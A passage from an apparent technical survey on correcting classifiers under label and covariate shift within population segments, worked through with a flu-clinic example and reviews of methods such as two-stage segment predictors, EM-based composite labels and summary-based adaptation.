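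Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, proves uniqueness under a rank condition that must hold in every segment. A lemma in the paper restates this condition for two labels as a requirement that x add information about the label beyond what s provides. That requirement is too weak, because x can meet it by adding information in only some segments. For example, if fever were equally common among adults with and without flu, it could still be informative for children, but temperature readings would not reveal the adult flu rate, however many were taken.

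An assumption that links the segments can fill such gaps. Cheng and colleagues assume that the logarithm of w(y, s) changes linearly with s, with a separate line for each label. If s is age in years, two ages at which the symptoms are informative are enough to determine both lines, and so the flu rate at every other age. This requires much less of the data, but the results for the other ages depend on the lines really being straight.

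Once we know the label frequencies in each segment, the correction for individual predictions is the usual one, applied inside the segment. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, prove that

Q(y|x, s) ∝ P(y|x, s) × Q(y|s) / P(y|s)

Neither P(s) nor Q(s) appears, so a change in the age mix alone doesn't alter any patient's segment-aware prediction.

The correction can matter even when the overall label frequencies stay the same. In an example from Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, a disease affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the source, but 10% and 50% in the target. If the two age groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 30% in both populations.

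The flu clinic could face a similar change. If it sees equal numbers of children and adults, and the flu rate rises to 30% among children and falls to 10% among adults, the overall rate is still 20%. Pooled label shift estimates the overall rate at 20.9%, so it barely adjusts the predictions. Yet a feverish child's chance of flu has risen from 42.9% to 56.3%, and a feverish adult's has fallen from 60% to 40%, so feverish children are now more likely than feverish adults to have flu.

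### Which within-segment assumption?

Dividing patients by age removes the error caused by the age mix, but we still have to decide whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. The table shows the flu rate that each assumption gives for a clinic with 80% children. In the first column of results, 42% of the children and 20% of the adults have a fever, as in the source. In the second, the children's fever rate has also risen to 60%.

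| Assumption | Only the age mix changes | Children's fever rate also rises |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled label shift | 32.0% | 58.2% |
| Pooled covariate shift | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| Within-segment label shift | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Within-segment covariate shift | 20.0% | 25.7% |

When only the mix of children and adults changes, both within-segment assumptions give the true flu rate. When more children have a fever, the two assumptions disagree again. Among children, label shift gives a flu rate of 50% and covariate shift gives 27.1%. The adults' fever rate hasn't changed, so both assumptions give a flu rate of 20% for adults. Averaged over all the clinic's patients, the flu rate is 44% under label shift and 25.7% under covariate shift.

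The two assumptions also disagree about whether the rule "fever means flu" has become less accurate. Within-segment label shift fixes how often the rule misses flu and how often it gives a false alarm in each segment. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use this to calculate the target error without target labels:

Σ Q(s) × [Q(flu|s) × miss rate(s) + Q(no flu|s) × false alarm rate(s)]

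For the clinic in the last column, this is 80% × 20% + 20% × 16% = 19.2%, slightly lower than the 21% error in the source. Under within-segment covariate shift, the error is 31.7%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the choice between the two within-segment assumptions doesn't matter. Tasche proves that if the rank condition holds and the distribution of features within each segment is unchanged, the assumptions are either both true or both false. A clinic can therefore compare the fever rate in each age group with the rate in the source data. If the rates match, both assumptions lead to the same answer, and covariate shift is easier to use.

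But matching features don't show that either assumption is true. Tasche gives a counterexample in which the features stay the same within each segment but the probability of one label is squared for every case. For the clinic's children, this would reduce the chance of flu given fever from 42.9% to 18.4%. The flu rate would fall from 20% to 7.8%, which the unchanged fever rate would not reveal.

Asiaee and Aryan focus mainly on fairness between groups. Equalized odds requires a rule to have the same miss rate and false alarm rate in every group. Within-segment label shift preserves these rates, so a rule that meets this criterion in the source also meets it in the target. Demographic parity requires the rule to give a positive prediction to the same share of each group, and this can fail when label frequencies change by different amounts. In simulated data, the gap in error rates stayed near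 3 percentage points however large the shift, while the gap in positive predictions grew from almost zero to more than 20 points. The simulations were built to satisfy the assumption, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often the assumption holds for real groups.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model's internal features. If these have the same distribution in every group among people with the same label, they still do when the label frequencies change, whereas features that match across groups only overall generally stop matching.

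The paper suggests that such changes could come from a new contraceptive pill that affects women but not men, or from updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. The second example is less convincing because new criteria can change who counts as having the disease. The newly included patients may have different symptoms from the rest, and P(x|y, s) would then change as well.

### Testing each segment

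A clinic can pass a pooled check of label shift even though the assumption fails in one of its segments. For example, a clinic might have equal numbers of children and adults, with a fever in 60% of the children and 5% of the adults. The overall fever rate is 32.5%, which is within the 20% to 75% range that pooled label shift allows, so the clinic passes with an estimated flu rate of 22.7%. The children also pass, since their fever rate must be between 30% and 90%. The adults fail, because under label shift at least 10% of them would have a fever even if none had flu. Their estimated flu rate is −10%, which is impossible.

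Conversely, a clinic that sees only adults can fail the pooled check even though nothing about flu in adults has changed. If 5% of its patients have flu, within-segment label shift implies a fever rate of 12.5%, which is below the pooled minimum of 20%.

Testing each segment requires enough patients in each. If the true fever rate among adults were 10%, the chance of seeing a rate of 5% or lower would be about 6% in a sample of 100 adults and less than 1% in a sample of 200. Testing more segments also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the assumption holds in every segment. Testing each segment at the 0.25% level lowers that probability to about 5%, but makes real failures harder to detect.

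*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* suggests another check, which uses the segments to test whether label shift holds for the full set of features. If it does, the pooled estimate of the label frequencies must equal the average of the separate segment estimates. At the clinic with 80% children, the two estimates are 32% and 20%, so label shift does not hold.

In this case, the patients' ages are enough to refute label shift on fever and age. Children make up half of the source patients with flu and half of those without it, so label shift would require half of the target patients to be children, whatever the flu rate. But comparing the estimates can also miss a failure. When the flu rate rose to 30% among children and fell to 10% among adults, the two estimates were 20.9% and 20%, and it would take a very large sample to tell them apart.

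Target labels don't help if we pool the segments before testing. In the example where the fever rate among flu patients falls from 90% to 80% in children and rises from 60% to 70% in adults, the pooled rate is 75% in both populations. A test that ignores age could not detect these changes, however many flu patients the clinic identified. If the clinic tests each age group separately and treats the source rates as known, it would need about 85 children with flu to have an 80% chance of detecting the change among children at the 5% level, and about 180 adults with flu to have the same chance among adults.

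The earlier tests that use target labels can also be used to check for within-segment covariate shift, with age as an extra feature. If the clinic records exact temperatures, Shah and Peters's limit on testing still applies within each segment.

### Choosing the segments

Finer segments can make the assumptions more plausible. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* gives the example of a test for an infection, whose sensitivity and specificity may differ between two datasets but stay the same within each combination of age group and gender. The flu clinic's "children" segment could be too broad. If toddlers and teenagers have fevers at different rates, a change in the proportion of toddlers would cause an error among children, just as a change in the proportion of children did among all patients. Adding English ability to the census data helped in a similar way for covariate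 shift.

Tasche proves that if label shift holds within each segment s, it also holds after we split the segments by another feature t, provided t was among the features the original assumption covered. This is because fixing the joint distribution of x and t given y and s also fixes the distribution of x given y, s and t. Without that condition, label shift can fail after the split. When fever rates changed from 90% and 60% to 80% and 70%, it held for fever alone but failed after we split patients by age, because the original assumption didn't cover age.

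Finer segments also leave less data in each. Suppose the second clinic has seen 80 children, 60% of them with a fever, and 20 adults, 20% of them with a fever. Even if we know the source rates exactly, assuming label shift within each segment only narrows the flu rate among adults to between zero and about 55%. The overall flu rate is less affected because adults make up only a fifth of the patients. Its margin of error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 18 for the pooled estimate. Small segments are therefore a bigger problem for making good predictions in each segment than for estimating one overall rate. In practice, we would also have to estimate the source rates from fewer patients. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues give unreliable training on small segments as one reason not to fit a separate model to each.

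If segments are so fine that all patients in a segment are identical in every recorded feature, the feature distribution within a segment cannot change. Every target distribution with overlap then satisfies within-segment label shift, so assuming it gives us no information about the labels.

A variable that x or y affects can be a bad choice for s, even if it predicts the label well. Suppose covariate shift holds for fever among children, so a feverish child has the same chance of flu at two clinics. We then segment the children by whether a doctor prescribed an antiviral drug. At the first clinic, doctors prescribe it to 80% of feverish children with flu and 10% of those without, and 85.7% of the feverish children who get the drug have flu. At the second clinic, doctors still prescribe it to 80% of feverish children with flu, but they also prescribe it to 40% of those without. Only 60% of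 the feverish children who get the drug there have flu, so covariate shift doesn't hold within that segment.

Label shift can fail for the same reason. If doctors at the first clinic prescribe the drug to 80% of children who have both flu and a fever, but only 20% of those with flu and no fever, 97% of the treated children with flu have a fever. If doctors at the second clinic treat 80% of all children with flu, 90% of the treated children with flu have a fever. Label shift would still hold within each segment if prescriptions depended only on whether the child had flu, since treated and untreated children with flu would then have fevers at the same rate. Age and sex are safer variables for defining segments because neither fever nor flu affects them.

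We may also have recorded the features that define the right segments without knowing which ones they are. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, consider a company that predicts which customers will leave. The proportion who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but within each state the distribution of the other features stays the same among those who leave and among those who stay. Chen and colleagues call this sparse joint shift because only the joint distribution of the label and a few features, here the state, changes. Their method searches for a weight that depends on the label and a few features and makes the distribution of the source features match the target's.

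Tasche proves that, under certain conditions, two sets of segments found by such a search can't give different answers. Suppose one analyst segments patients by age and another by sex. Each finds a distribution of features and labels that satisfies within-segment label shift for their own segments and exactly matches the target's distribution of all the features, including both age and sex. By the result on finer segments, both distributions also satisfy within-segment label shift for the combinations of age and sex. If the remaining features satisfy the rank condition within every combination, only one such distribution can match the target's features, so the two must be the same.

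This works only if enough features are left over. Chen and colleagues point out that if each candidate set can contain more than half of the features, two sets together may include every feature. Even when the answer is unique, it assumes that label shift holds within the segments defined by at least one of the sets searched.

In tests on real datasets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues reduced the error in estimating a predictor's performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But Tasche found inconsistencies in their algorithms that could interfere with finding the best solution. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* still describes finding suitable segments from data as an open problem.

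### Factorizable joint shift and generalized label shift

Factorizable joint shift relaxes the standard assumptions without using segments. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, define it by an importance weight of the form u(x) v(y), which reduces to covariate shift when v is constant and to label shift when u is constant. In their example, a hospital's data over-represent both rich people and people in poor health, and the two biases multiply. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) takes an earlier finding, that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, and extends it to labels of any kind.

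Because of this flexibility, the target features alone don't identify the flu rate. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* reports that with two labels, for every possible flu rate, some factorizable joint shift fits the target features. For the children, a factorizable joint shift preserves the odds ratio, which is the odds of flu with a fever divided by the odds without one, and is 21 in the source. When 60% of the children have a fever, the flu rate is 27.1% under covariate shift and 50% under label shift, and the odds ratio is 21 in both cases. We can construct a table with the same fever rate and odds ratio for any other flu rate between 0% and 100%, exclusive.

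Extra constraints can restore a unique answer. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) multiplies every P(x|y) by the same function of x and requires each product to remain a probability distribution. It proves that the answer is unique when the original distributions are linearly independent and the target contains every class. If fever is the only feature, the function must equal one everywhere, so the assumption reduces to label shift.

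Within-segment label shift is neither more nor less general than factorizable joint shift. Its weight w(y, s) can differ for every combination of label and segment, and it factorizes only if the odds of flu change by the same factor in each segment. When the flu rate rises from 20% to 50% among children and stays at 20% among adults, the odds quadruple for children but don't change for adults. This shift doesn't factorize, but the flu rates are still identified if both clinics record age.

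Generalized label shift instead assumes that Q(z|y) = P(z|y) for a summary of the features, z = g(x). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two collections of handwritten digits, where the outlines may look alike even though the images differ. If the assumption holds for z and a predictor based on z has an invertible confusion matrix, black box shift estimation gives the right weights. A constant summary always satisfies the assumption but is useless for prediction, so the difficulty is finding a summary that is both stable and informative.

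Discarding information this way helps when the discarded part is a nuisance, such as the style of a digit image, but it can hurt when that part explains the change. In the clinic with 80% children, a summary that kept fever and dropped age would bring back the incorrect flu rate of 32%.

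## How is a predictor fitted when there are many segments, some of them small?

Suppose the first flu clinic has tested thousands of children but only 40 adults, and it wants to estimate how often a feverish adult has flu. About eight of the adults have a fever. The share of those eight who have flu is right on average, but it typically differs from the true 60% by about 17 percentage points. If the clinic pools all its patients, its estimate is close to the children's figure of 42.9%, which has almost no sampling error but is 17 points too low for adults. The average of the two estimates is typically off by 12 points. Averaging halves both the sampling error of the first estimate and the bias of the second, and the sampling error is as likely to offset the bias as to add to it.

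Separate estimates are unbiased if the within-segment assumption holds, but they are noisy. Pooled estimates are stable but biased. If b is the bias of the pooled estimate and v is the variance of the separate one, the best average of the two gives the separate estimate a weight of

b² / (b² + v)

This is about 50% with 40 adults and 91% with 400. In practice the clinic doesn't know b and would have to estimate it from the same few adults.

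A correction for shift needs the source relation P(y|x, s) and the importance weights in each segment. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that noise in the weights does harm even when the weights are right on average. With many segments, an analyst also has to decide how fully to weight the data in each one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* considers this choice for a single population.

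We can pool the segments to fit the predictor, but not to estimate the target's label frequencies. Asiaee and Aryan start from one predictor that takes the segment as an input, then estimate the label frequencies separately in each segment, by EM or black box shift estimation. They use these estimates to correct the predictions in each segment, then choose a threshold for each segment so that every segment receives the same share of positive predictions. With two labels, each segment adds only one unknown rate, but the estimate of that rate can be very uncertain in a small segment.

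### Sharing predictors between segments

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues share information through the predictor and keep the weights separate. They assume that every segment has labelled source records and unlabelled target records, and they want a good predictor for each segment. Their method has six steps:

1. Split the labelled source data into a base part and a tuning part.
2. Group similar segments into clusters, and add one cluster that contains every segment.
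3. Train one base model on each cluster, using the base part.
4. In each segment, estimate importance weights from that segment's own source and target records.
5. In each segment, find the linear combination of base models that best predicts the labels in the tuning part.
6. Refine this combination on the segment's weighted tuning data, with a penalty for moving away from it.

For step 2, an analyst can group segments using outside knowledge, such as which continent a country is in, or by measuring how similar the segments are. The similarity measure is a kernel discrepancy like the one Lipton and colleagues used to check label shift, but it compares features and labels together. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues generally chose as many clusters as they could without leaving any segment in a cluster of its own. For online news articles segmented by day of the week, this put Saturday and Sunday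 in one cluster and the working days in another. For apartment prices, it put California, Massachusetts and New Jersey in the same cluster.

Steps 5 and 6 solve two minimisation problems. If h₁, …, h_M are the base models and ℓ is the loss, the combining step chooses the coefficients β that minimise

average of ℓ(y, β₁h₁(x) + … + β_M h_M(x))

over the segment's tuning data. By default, the squared coefficients may add up to at most one, which limits overfitting. The refining step then chooses the predictor f that minimises

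average of ŵ(x, y) ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ × (distance of f from the combination)

where ŵ is the segment's estimated weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The combining step suits small segments because it has few coefficients to estimate. Suppose the flu clinic adds a small segment of teenagers and uses its models for children and adults as the base models. It then has to estimate only two coefficients for the teenagers. If an equal mixture fits them best, the predicted chance of flu is 51.4% for a teenager with a fever and 6.7% for one without.

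The combining step uses no weights, so its result describes the source. The refining step makes the whole correction for shift, and the penalty limits that correction. In the earlier example of label shift among children, the chance of flu given fever rises from 42.9% to 75%. If a strong penalty let the predictor move only halfway, it would give feverish children a 59% chance. The penalty therefore protects a small segment from noise but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. Under label shift, multiplying the combination's predicted probabilities by Q(y|s) / P(y|s) and rescaling them avoids much of this problem without refitting. Under covariate shift the problem is smaller, because the true source probabilities are also correct for the target.

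### The error bound

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues proved an upper limit on the refined predictor's average loss in a segment's target population. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it exceeds the loss of the best available predictor by no more than

2L × W + 2ηL × [ 2ν √tr(K) / n + 3 √(log(2/δ) / 2n) + ‖g‖ / n ]

where n is the number of source records in the segment. L limits both the size of the loss and how quickly it changes with the prediction, and η is the largest true importance weight. The parts have these meanings:

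- **W** is the average absolute error of the estimated weights. For black box shift estimation it shrinks like 1/√n. For the covariate-shift method that the paper analyses, it shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of four.
- **ν** measures how far the refining step has to search. It adds the distance between the best combination of base models and the best target predictor to the error from learning the combination, which shrinks like 1/√n. K is a matrix of similarities between the segment's records, and √tr(K) typically grows like √n, so the whole term shrinks as the segment grows.
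- **The logarithm term** allows for an unlucky sample. It depends only on n and on how much confidence we want.
- **‖g‖** is the square root of the sum of the combination's squared predictions on the segment's records. Divided by n, it also shrinks like 1/√n.

Other segments help only by reducing ν, which is small if they supply base models close to the right predictor for this segment. Similar segments are not enough to make ν zero, because the best combination of base models is the best one for the source. Under label shift, some distance therefore remains even when the base models are perfect.

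The bound shows what affects the error, but it is far too loose to predict the error in a small segment. For a loss between 0 and 1, a largest weight of 2.5, 100 source records and δ = 5%, the logarithm term contributes 2.04 to the bound, more than twice the largest possible loss. Reducing this contribution to 0.1 would take about 41,500 records. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues call the assumptions restrictive and present the result as a source of intuition.

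They also use it to compare their method with correcting each segment separately. The separate correction would fit an unweighted predictor to one segment, then refine it with weights and a similar penalty. The learning error of the unweighted predictor shrinks like n^(−1/4), while that of a combination of base models shrinks like n^(−1/2). But the unweighted predictor can be any predictor in the class, so it may get closer to the right answer in a large segment, or in one unlike the others.

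### What the experiments compare

In a simulation with 20 segments, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues generated outcomes from

y = a(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄) + a wavy term in x₁ and x₂ + noise

where a runs from −2 in one segment to 2 in another. The features average 0 in the source and 1 in the target. When all four features equal 1, the first part of the formula ranges from 6 to −6 depending on the segment, so a segment-blind predictor is bound to do badly. The two-stage method had the lowest error at sample sizes from 1,000 to 10,000. Its error fell as the sample grew, as did that of a pooled method that used the segment as a feature. The other four methods showed no clear improvement with more data.

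The pooled assumption also holds in this simulation, provided that the mix of segments doesn't change. The features have the same distribution in every segment, both before and after the shift, so they can't be used to infer which segment a case belongs to. P(y|x) therefore averages the segments in the same proportions in both populations. The method did better because it fitted different predictors to different segments, not because it made a weaker assumption about shift.

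The researchers then tested their method on five public datasets, mainly against a doubly robust method by Reddi and colleagues (2015), which fits an unweighted predictor to all the segments together and then refines it with weights. All figures are losses in the target (lower is better) relative to ordinary boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and here make no correction for shift.

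| Prediction task | Segments | Pooled correction | Pooled correction, segment as a feature | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | Type of employer | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.901 |
| Response to a bank's campaign | Occupation | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.925 |
| Customer type | Anonymous category | 0.978 | 1.025 | 0.834 |
| Apartment price | US state | 1.000 | 0.774 | 0.524 |
| Shares of a news article | Day of the week | 1.011 | 0.994 | 0.949 |

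The two-stage method did best on all five. For income, the bank campaign and news articles, its lead over the next-best method was only about 1.5 to 2 times the standard error of each figure. Its lead was much clearer for apartments, where the method almost halved the loss of the boosted trees. Pooled correction made no difference there, which suggests the gain came from modelling each state's prices rather than from handling the shift.

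The way the researchers created the shifts supports this reading. They assigned apartments of more than 2,000 square feet to the target with probability 80% and smaller ones with probability 20%. They used a similar rule for news articles, based on how widely earlier articles with the same keywords had been shared. In the income and bank campaign datasets they dropped half the positive cases from the target, and in the customer dataset they resampled the four classes to fixed proportions. Each rule depended on only one feature or only the label, and was the same in every segment, so the sampling argument for covariate shift and label shift implies that the ordinary pooled assumption was true in all five datasets.

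Their last test used data from Meta in which the shift occurred naturally. Each record pairs a user with a city, and the task is to predict whether the city is the user's main location. The labels come from a survey. About 50,000 users supplied the source data and 12,000 the target data. The 21 segments were 20 countries and one for everywhere else. The source had about 5 candidate cities per user and the target had 11.5, so the share of positive pairs fell from 20% to 8%.

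The two-stage method's loss was 0.852 times that of the model Meta was using. The ratio was 0.974 for boosted trees, 0.930 for pooled correction, and 0.917 for pooled correction with the country as a feature. Two existing methods for combining several source populations, which use neural networks and learned mixtures of distributions, had ratios of 1.36 and 1.88. They took 47 and 60 minutes to run, while the two-stage method took 5 minutes.

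Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues describe this shift as label shift within each country, because the target has more wrong cities per user. This description holds only if the extra wrong cities resemble the ones in the survey. If the survey offered users the most plausible cities, the others would be easier to rule out, and P(x|y, s) would change.

Borrowing from other segments should help most in small segments, but the results by country are too noisy to show whether it did. The two-stage method had the lowest loss in 17 of the 21 segments. The four exceptions were among the five segments with the largest standard errors, so they probably had the fewest users. In one of them, its loss was 36% above that of Meta's model, with a standard error of 48 percentage points.

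None of these experiments includes a method that corrects each segment separately. The appendix has one partial comparison on the Meta data, in which a version without the refining step did worse in all 21 segments. But the refining step both applies the weights and fits a more flexible predictor to the segment, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the weaker assumption about shift and how much comes from segment-specific predictors. Running the same method with one set of weights for all segments would separate the two, since only the assumption about shift would differ.

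### Sharing the correction between segments

The estimated label frequencies can borrow strength too. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk assume within-segment label shift and describe Q(y|s) with a single regression for all segments. For flu, this is

log [ Q(flu|s) / Q(no flu|s) ] = θ₀ + θ₁s

where s may be one number, such as age, or a list of several characteristics. If a health service divides its patients by two age groups, two sexes and ten hospitals, it has 40 segments and so 40 flu rates to estimate. A regression in which age, sex and hospital each have a separate effect needs only 12 numbers.

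Since the target labels are missing, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk fit the regression with the EM algorithm. In each round, their version refits the regression to the corrected probabilities as if they were labels, whereas the version by Saerens and colleagues averages those probabilities. In tests on artificial data and on hospital records from the MIMIC database, the new method had higher accuracy on target cases, averaged over the classes, than existing methods. Its advantage was largest when label frequencies had changed within segments but not overall.

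Suppose 20% of source patients have flu at every age, and the rate in the target is 30% among 10-year-olds and 10% among 40-year-olds. The regression puts the target rate among 25-year-olds at 17.9%, even if the target includes very few of them. If the true rate at 25 is different, perhaps because many 25-year-olds have young children, the estimate will be wrong despite being precise.

Cheng and colleagues build the same kind of link into the weights themselves:

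w(y, s) = exp(a_y + b_y s)

With two labels and a numerical s, the formula has four numbers to estimate. Setting both b's to zero gives ordinary label shift on the full set of features. The formula changes each prediction's log-odds by (a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)s. That change is zero under covariate shift and the same for every case under label shift, but here it can vary with the segment.

Unlike the regression for Q(y|s), this model also restricts the mix of segments. In the age example, suppose 10-year-olds and 40-year-olds are as common in the target as in the source. The weights at 25 must then lie on the same two lines, which again gives a flu rate of 17.9% but also implies that the share of 25-year-olds is 3% smaller in the target. The clinic could check this against its records without testing anyone for flu. A poor match would show that the formula is wrong, but label shift could still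 hold within each age.

For a unique answer, both labels must be possible in the source for every combination of features. To see why two informative ages are then enough to fix all four numbers, let g(x, s) be the source probability of flu. The ratio of target to source frequency for a case is

w(no flu, s) × [1 − g(x, s)] + w(flu, s) × g(x, s)

For the children in the earlier label-shift example, this ratio is 60/42 = 1.43 with a fever and 40/58 = 0.69 without. Solving the two equations gives weights of 2.5 for flu and 0.625 for no flu. Repeating this at a second age determines both lines. If fever were unrelated to flu at some age, the two equations for that age would be the same, and that age would not help determine the lines.

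To estimate the model, Cheng and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the labelled source data to obtain g. They then combine the source and target records and choose the a's and b's that best predict which population each record came from. This second step is like fitting the classifier used to estimate weights under covariate shift, except that the odds must follow the formula above. The method doesn't require a model of the feature distribution, but an error in g carries over into the weights.

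The method was tested in a simulation with two segments. In the source, 80% of one segment and 20% of the other had a positive label. In the target, the shares were 17% and 75%, so a predictor that had learned to rely on the segment would perform badly there. The table gives average accuracy over 500 repetitions.

| Predictor | 500 records from each population | 2,000 records from each population |
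|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Source data reweighted, predictor refitted | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues' correction | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Fitted with target labels | 85.3% | 85.1% |

The method comes close to the result with target labels, and more data makes no difference to the uncorrected predictor. But the reweighted predictor uses weights from the same model, so the comparison leaves out ordinary label-shift correction. Within each segment, only one feature is informative about the label, and its distribution given the label is the same in both segments, so ordinary label shift holds for that feature taken by itself. We can calculate from the simulation's distributions that a predictor using only this feature would be right about 77% of the time with no correction and 78% with ordinary label-shift correction. Ignoring the segment would therefore give most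 of the gain over 53.5%, and the within-segment correction adds about another 6 points.

The second test used the waterbirds dataset, which consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the source, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the target, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The background is the segment. A neural network trained on other images turns each picture into 512 features. The corrected predictor was right for 90.7% of target pictures, compared with 73.8% without correction, 89.4% with reweighting and 93.6% with target labels. Always answering "landbird" would be right 78% of the time, more often than the uncorrected predictor, because only 22% of the target birds are waterbirds.

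The corrected predictor found 71% of the waterbirds, compared with 60% for the reweighted one, but it estimated their share slightly less accurately, at 24.1% compared with 23.0%. The true share was 22.2%. The correction also made the estimate of the predictor's performance more accurate. One common measure of performance is the probability that a random waterbird gets a higher score than a random landbird. Cheng and colleagues' method estimated this at 0.90 for its own predictor, and the true value was 0.93. Without correction, the estimate was 0.93 and the true value was 0.79.

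The comparisons again left out ordinary label-shift correction. Neither test shows how well the method shares information between segments, either. With only two segments and two labels, there are four weights, which the four numbers in the formula can always match exactly. The assumption of straight lines therefore had no effect, and the tests don't show what happens with dozens of small segments, where it would matter.

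### Adapting to published summaries

A hospital may refuse to share patient records but still publish how many patients it had in each age group, how many had a fever and how many had flu. Such totals can be more informative than unlabelled records because they include the outcome, which here is flu.

Suppose the second clinic reports that 48% of its children had a fever and 30% had flu. Label shift fits these figures, since 30% × 90% + 70% × 30% = 48%. Under covariate shift, a 48% fever rate would imply that only 22% had flu. The published totals therefore favour label shift, and we could not have told this from fever records alone. If we accept label shift, we can put the published flu rate into the correction formula, and a feverish child's chance of flu becomes 56.3%.

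*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) adapts a predictor to such totals without assuming covariate shift or label shift. It treats the source as a random distortion of the target, in which many small regions of the data have become more or less common by chance, so both P(x) and P(y|x) can change. Jin and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in repeated psychology experiments.

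Their method, SAGE, makes one adjustment to the parameters of a source-trained predictor:

new parameters = old parameters − γ H⁻¹ Ψ

Ψ estimates the gradient, the direction in which the target loss rises fastest, and H measures how sharply the loss curves. Calculating the gradient directly would require individual target records. Zhang and Rothenhäusler instead use the source data to learn how each record's gradient depends on its segment, features and outcome, then insert the target's published averages.

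The step size γ determines how far to trust the summaries. With n source records and summaries based on m target records, the best value under their model is

γ = (1/n + δ²) / (1/n + δ² + 1/m)

where δ² measures the strength of the shift. They estimate it by checking how much the source and target averages differ beyond what sampling would explain. With 5,000 source records and 300 target records, γ is only 6% if there has been no shift, because the target summaries add little to what the source already shows. If the squared differences are on average 3.8 times as large as sampling alone would produce, γ is 75%. Small target samples reduce γ, so the method adjusts less when the summaries are noisy.

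One of their tests was to predict blood lead levels from a US health survey, using a predictor trained on data from at least ten years earlier. The segments were racial groups. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over 15 pairs of years. Entropy balancing, the main existing alternative, reweights the source records until their averages match the published ones.

| Method | Summaries from 800 people | Summaries from 10 people |
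|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Step size that ignores the shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Full step (γ = 1) | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Best possible step size | 0.074 | 0.078 |

With summaries from 800 people, SAGE takes almost a full step and does as well as the best possible step size. With only 10 people, it reduces the error by a fifth on average, although not for every pair of years. It does only slightly better than a full step in this case, but for some pairs the full step is worse than no adaptation. For the longest gaps between years, the differences depart from the random pattern the theory assumes, so the method can work when its model is only roughly right.

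Results were more mixed for hospital payments under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Zhang and Rothenhäusler trained a neural network on Californian hospitals and adapted its last layer to seven Midwestern states, using summaries of 80 records from each. The error fell by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but hardly changed in Missouri and Indiana. A third test involved predicting sales at nine shops from a tenth shop's records. SAGE improved on the original predictor at all nine, while entropy balancing matched or beat it at three.

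## What can be recovered when the segments are not recorded?

Suppose the second flu clinic doesn't record its patients' ages. As before, 80% of them are children, 20% of each age group have flu, and 37.6% of all the patients have a fever. When both clinics recorded age, treating children and adults separately gave the right flu rate, but now the second clinic can't calculate a fever rate for each group. How much it can still learn depends on what the first clinic recorded and on what may have changed within the age groups.

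### Segments recorded only in the source

If the first clinic recorded age, we can treat the label and the segment as one composite label, (y, s). The flu clinic then has four composite labels: child with flu, child without flu, adult with flu and adult without flu. Within-segment label shift keeps P(x|y, s) fixed, so it is ordinary label shift for the composite label. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, therefore estimate the target frequencies of the composite labels with the EM algorithm, then apply the usual correction:

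Q(y, s|x) ∝ P(y, s|x) × Q(y, s) / P(y, s)

Adding up the results over the segments gives Q(y|x), so nobody needs to know a target patient's age.

The cost is that the features have to do more work. If a, b, c and d are the target shares of children with flu, children without flu, adults with flu and adults without flu, the fever rate gives one equation:

0.9a + 0.3b + 0.6c + 0.1d = 0.376

The four shares add up to one, which leaves three unknowns. Any flu rate from 12.7% (if all the patients are children) to 55.2% (if all are adults) fits the data. If EM starts from the source frequencies, it stops at a flu rate of about 30% with 55% children, although the truth is 20% with 80% children. For the answer to be unique, the four distributions P(x|y, s) must be linearly independent, so x must take at least four values. Sun and colleagues suggest that it is enough for the features to contain some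 information that distinguishes the composite labels, but fever has a different frequency in each of the four groups here and the answer is still not unique.

A second feature can be enough, even if it is only a rough guide to age. Suppose both clinics record whether a patient weighs more than 40 kg, and 20% of children and 95% of adults do, whatever their symptoms or diagnosis. If 35% of the second clinic's patients weigh more than 40 kg, 80% must be children. The fever rate is 30.1% among the heavier patients and 41.7% among the lighter ones. Since we know how many children and adults are in each weight group, we can solve for the fever rates by age, which are 42% for children and 20% for adults. Each fever rate gives a flu rate of 20% for that age group.

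Sun and colleagues also change how they train the predictor. If nearly all the source patients with a disease are men, a neural network may mostly learn to recognise men. They therefore train the network as if all the composite labels were equally common, then restore the source frequencies and calibrate the result. When there are many composite labels, they suggest adding a prior to EM so that the estimated frequency of a rare group doesn't depend on just a few cases.

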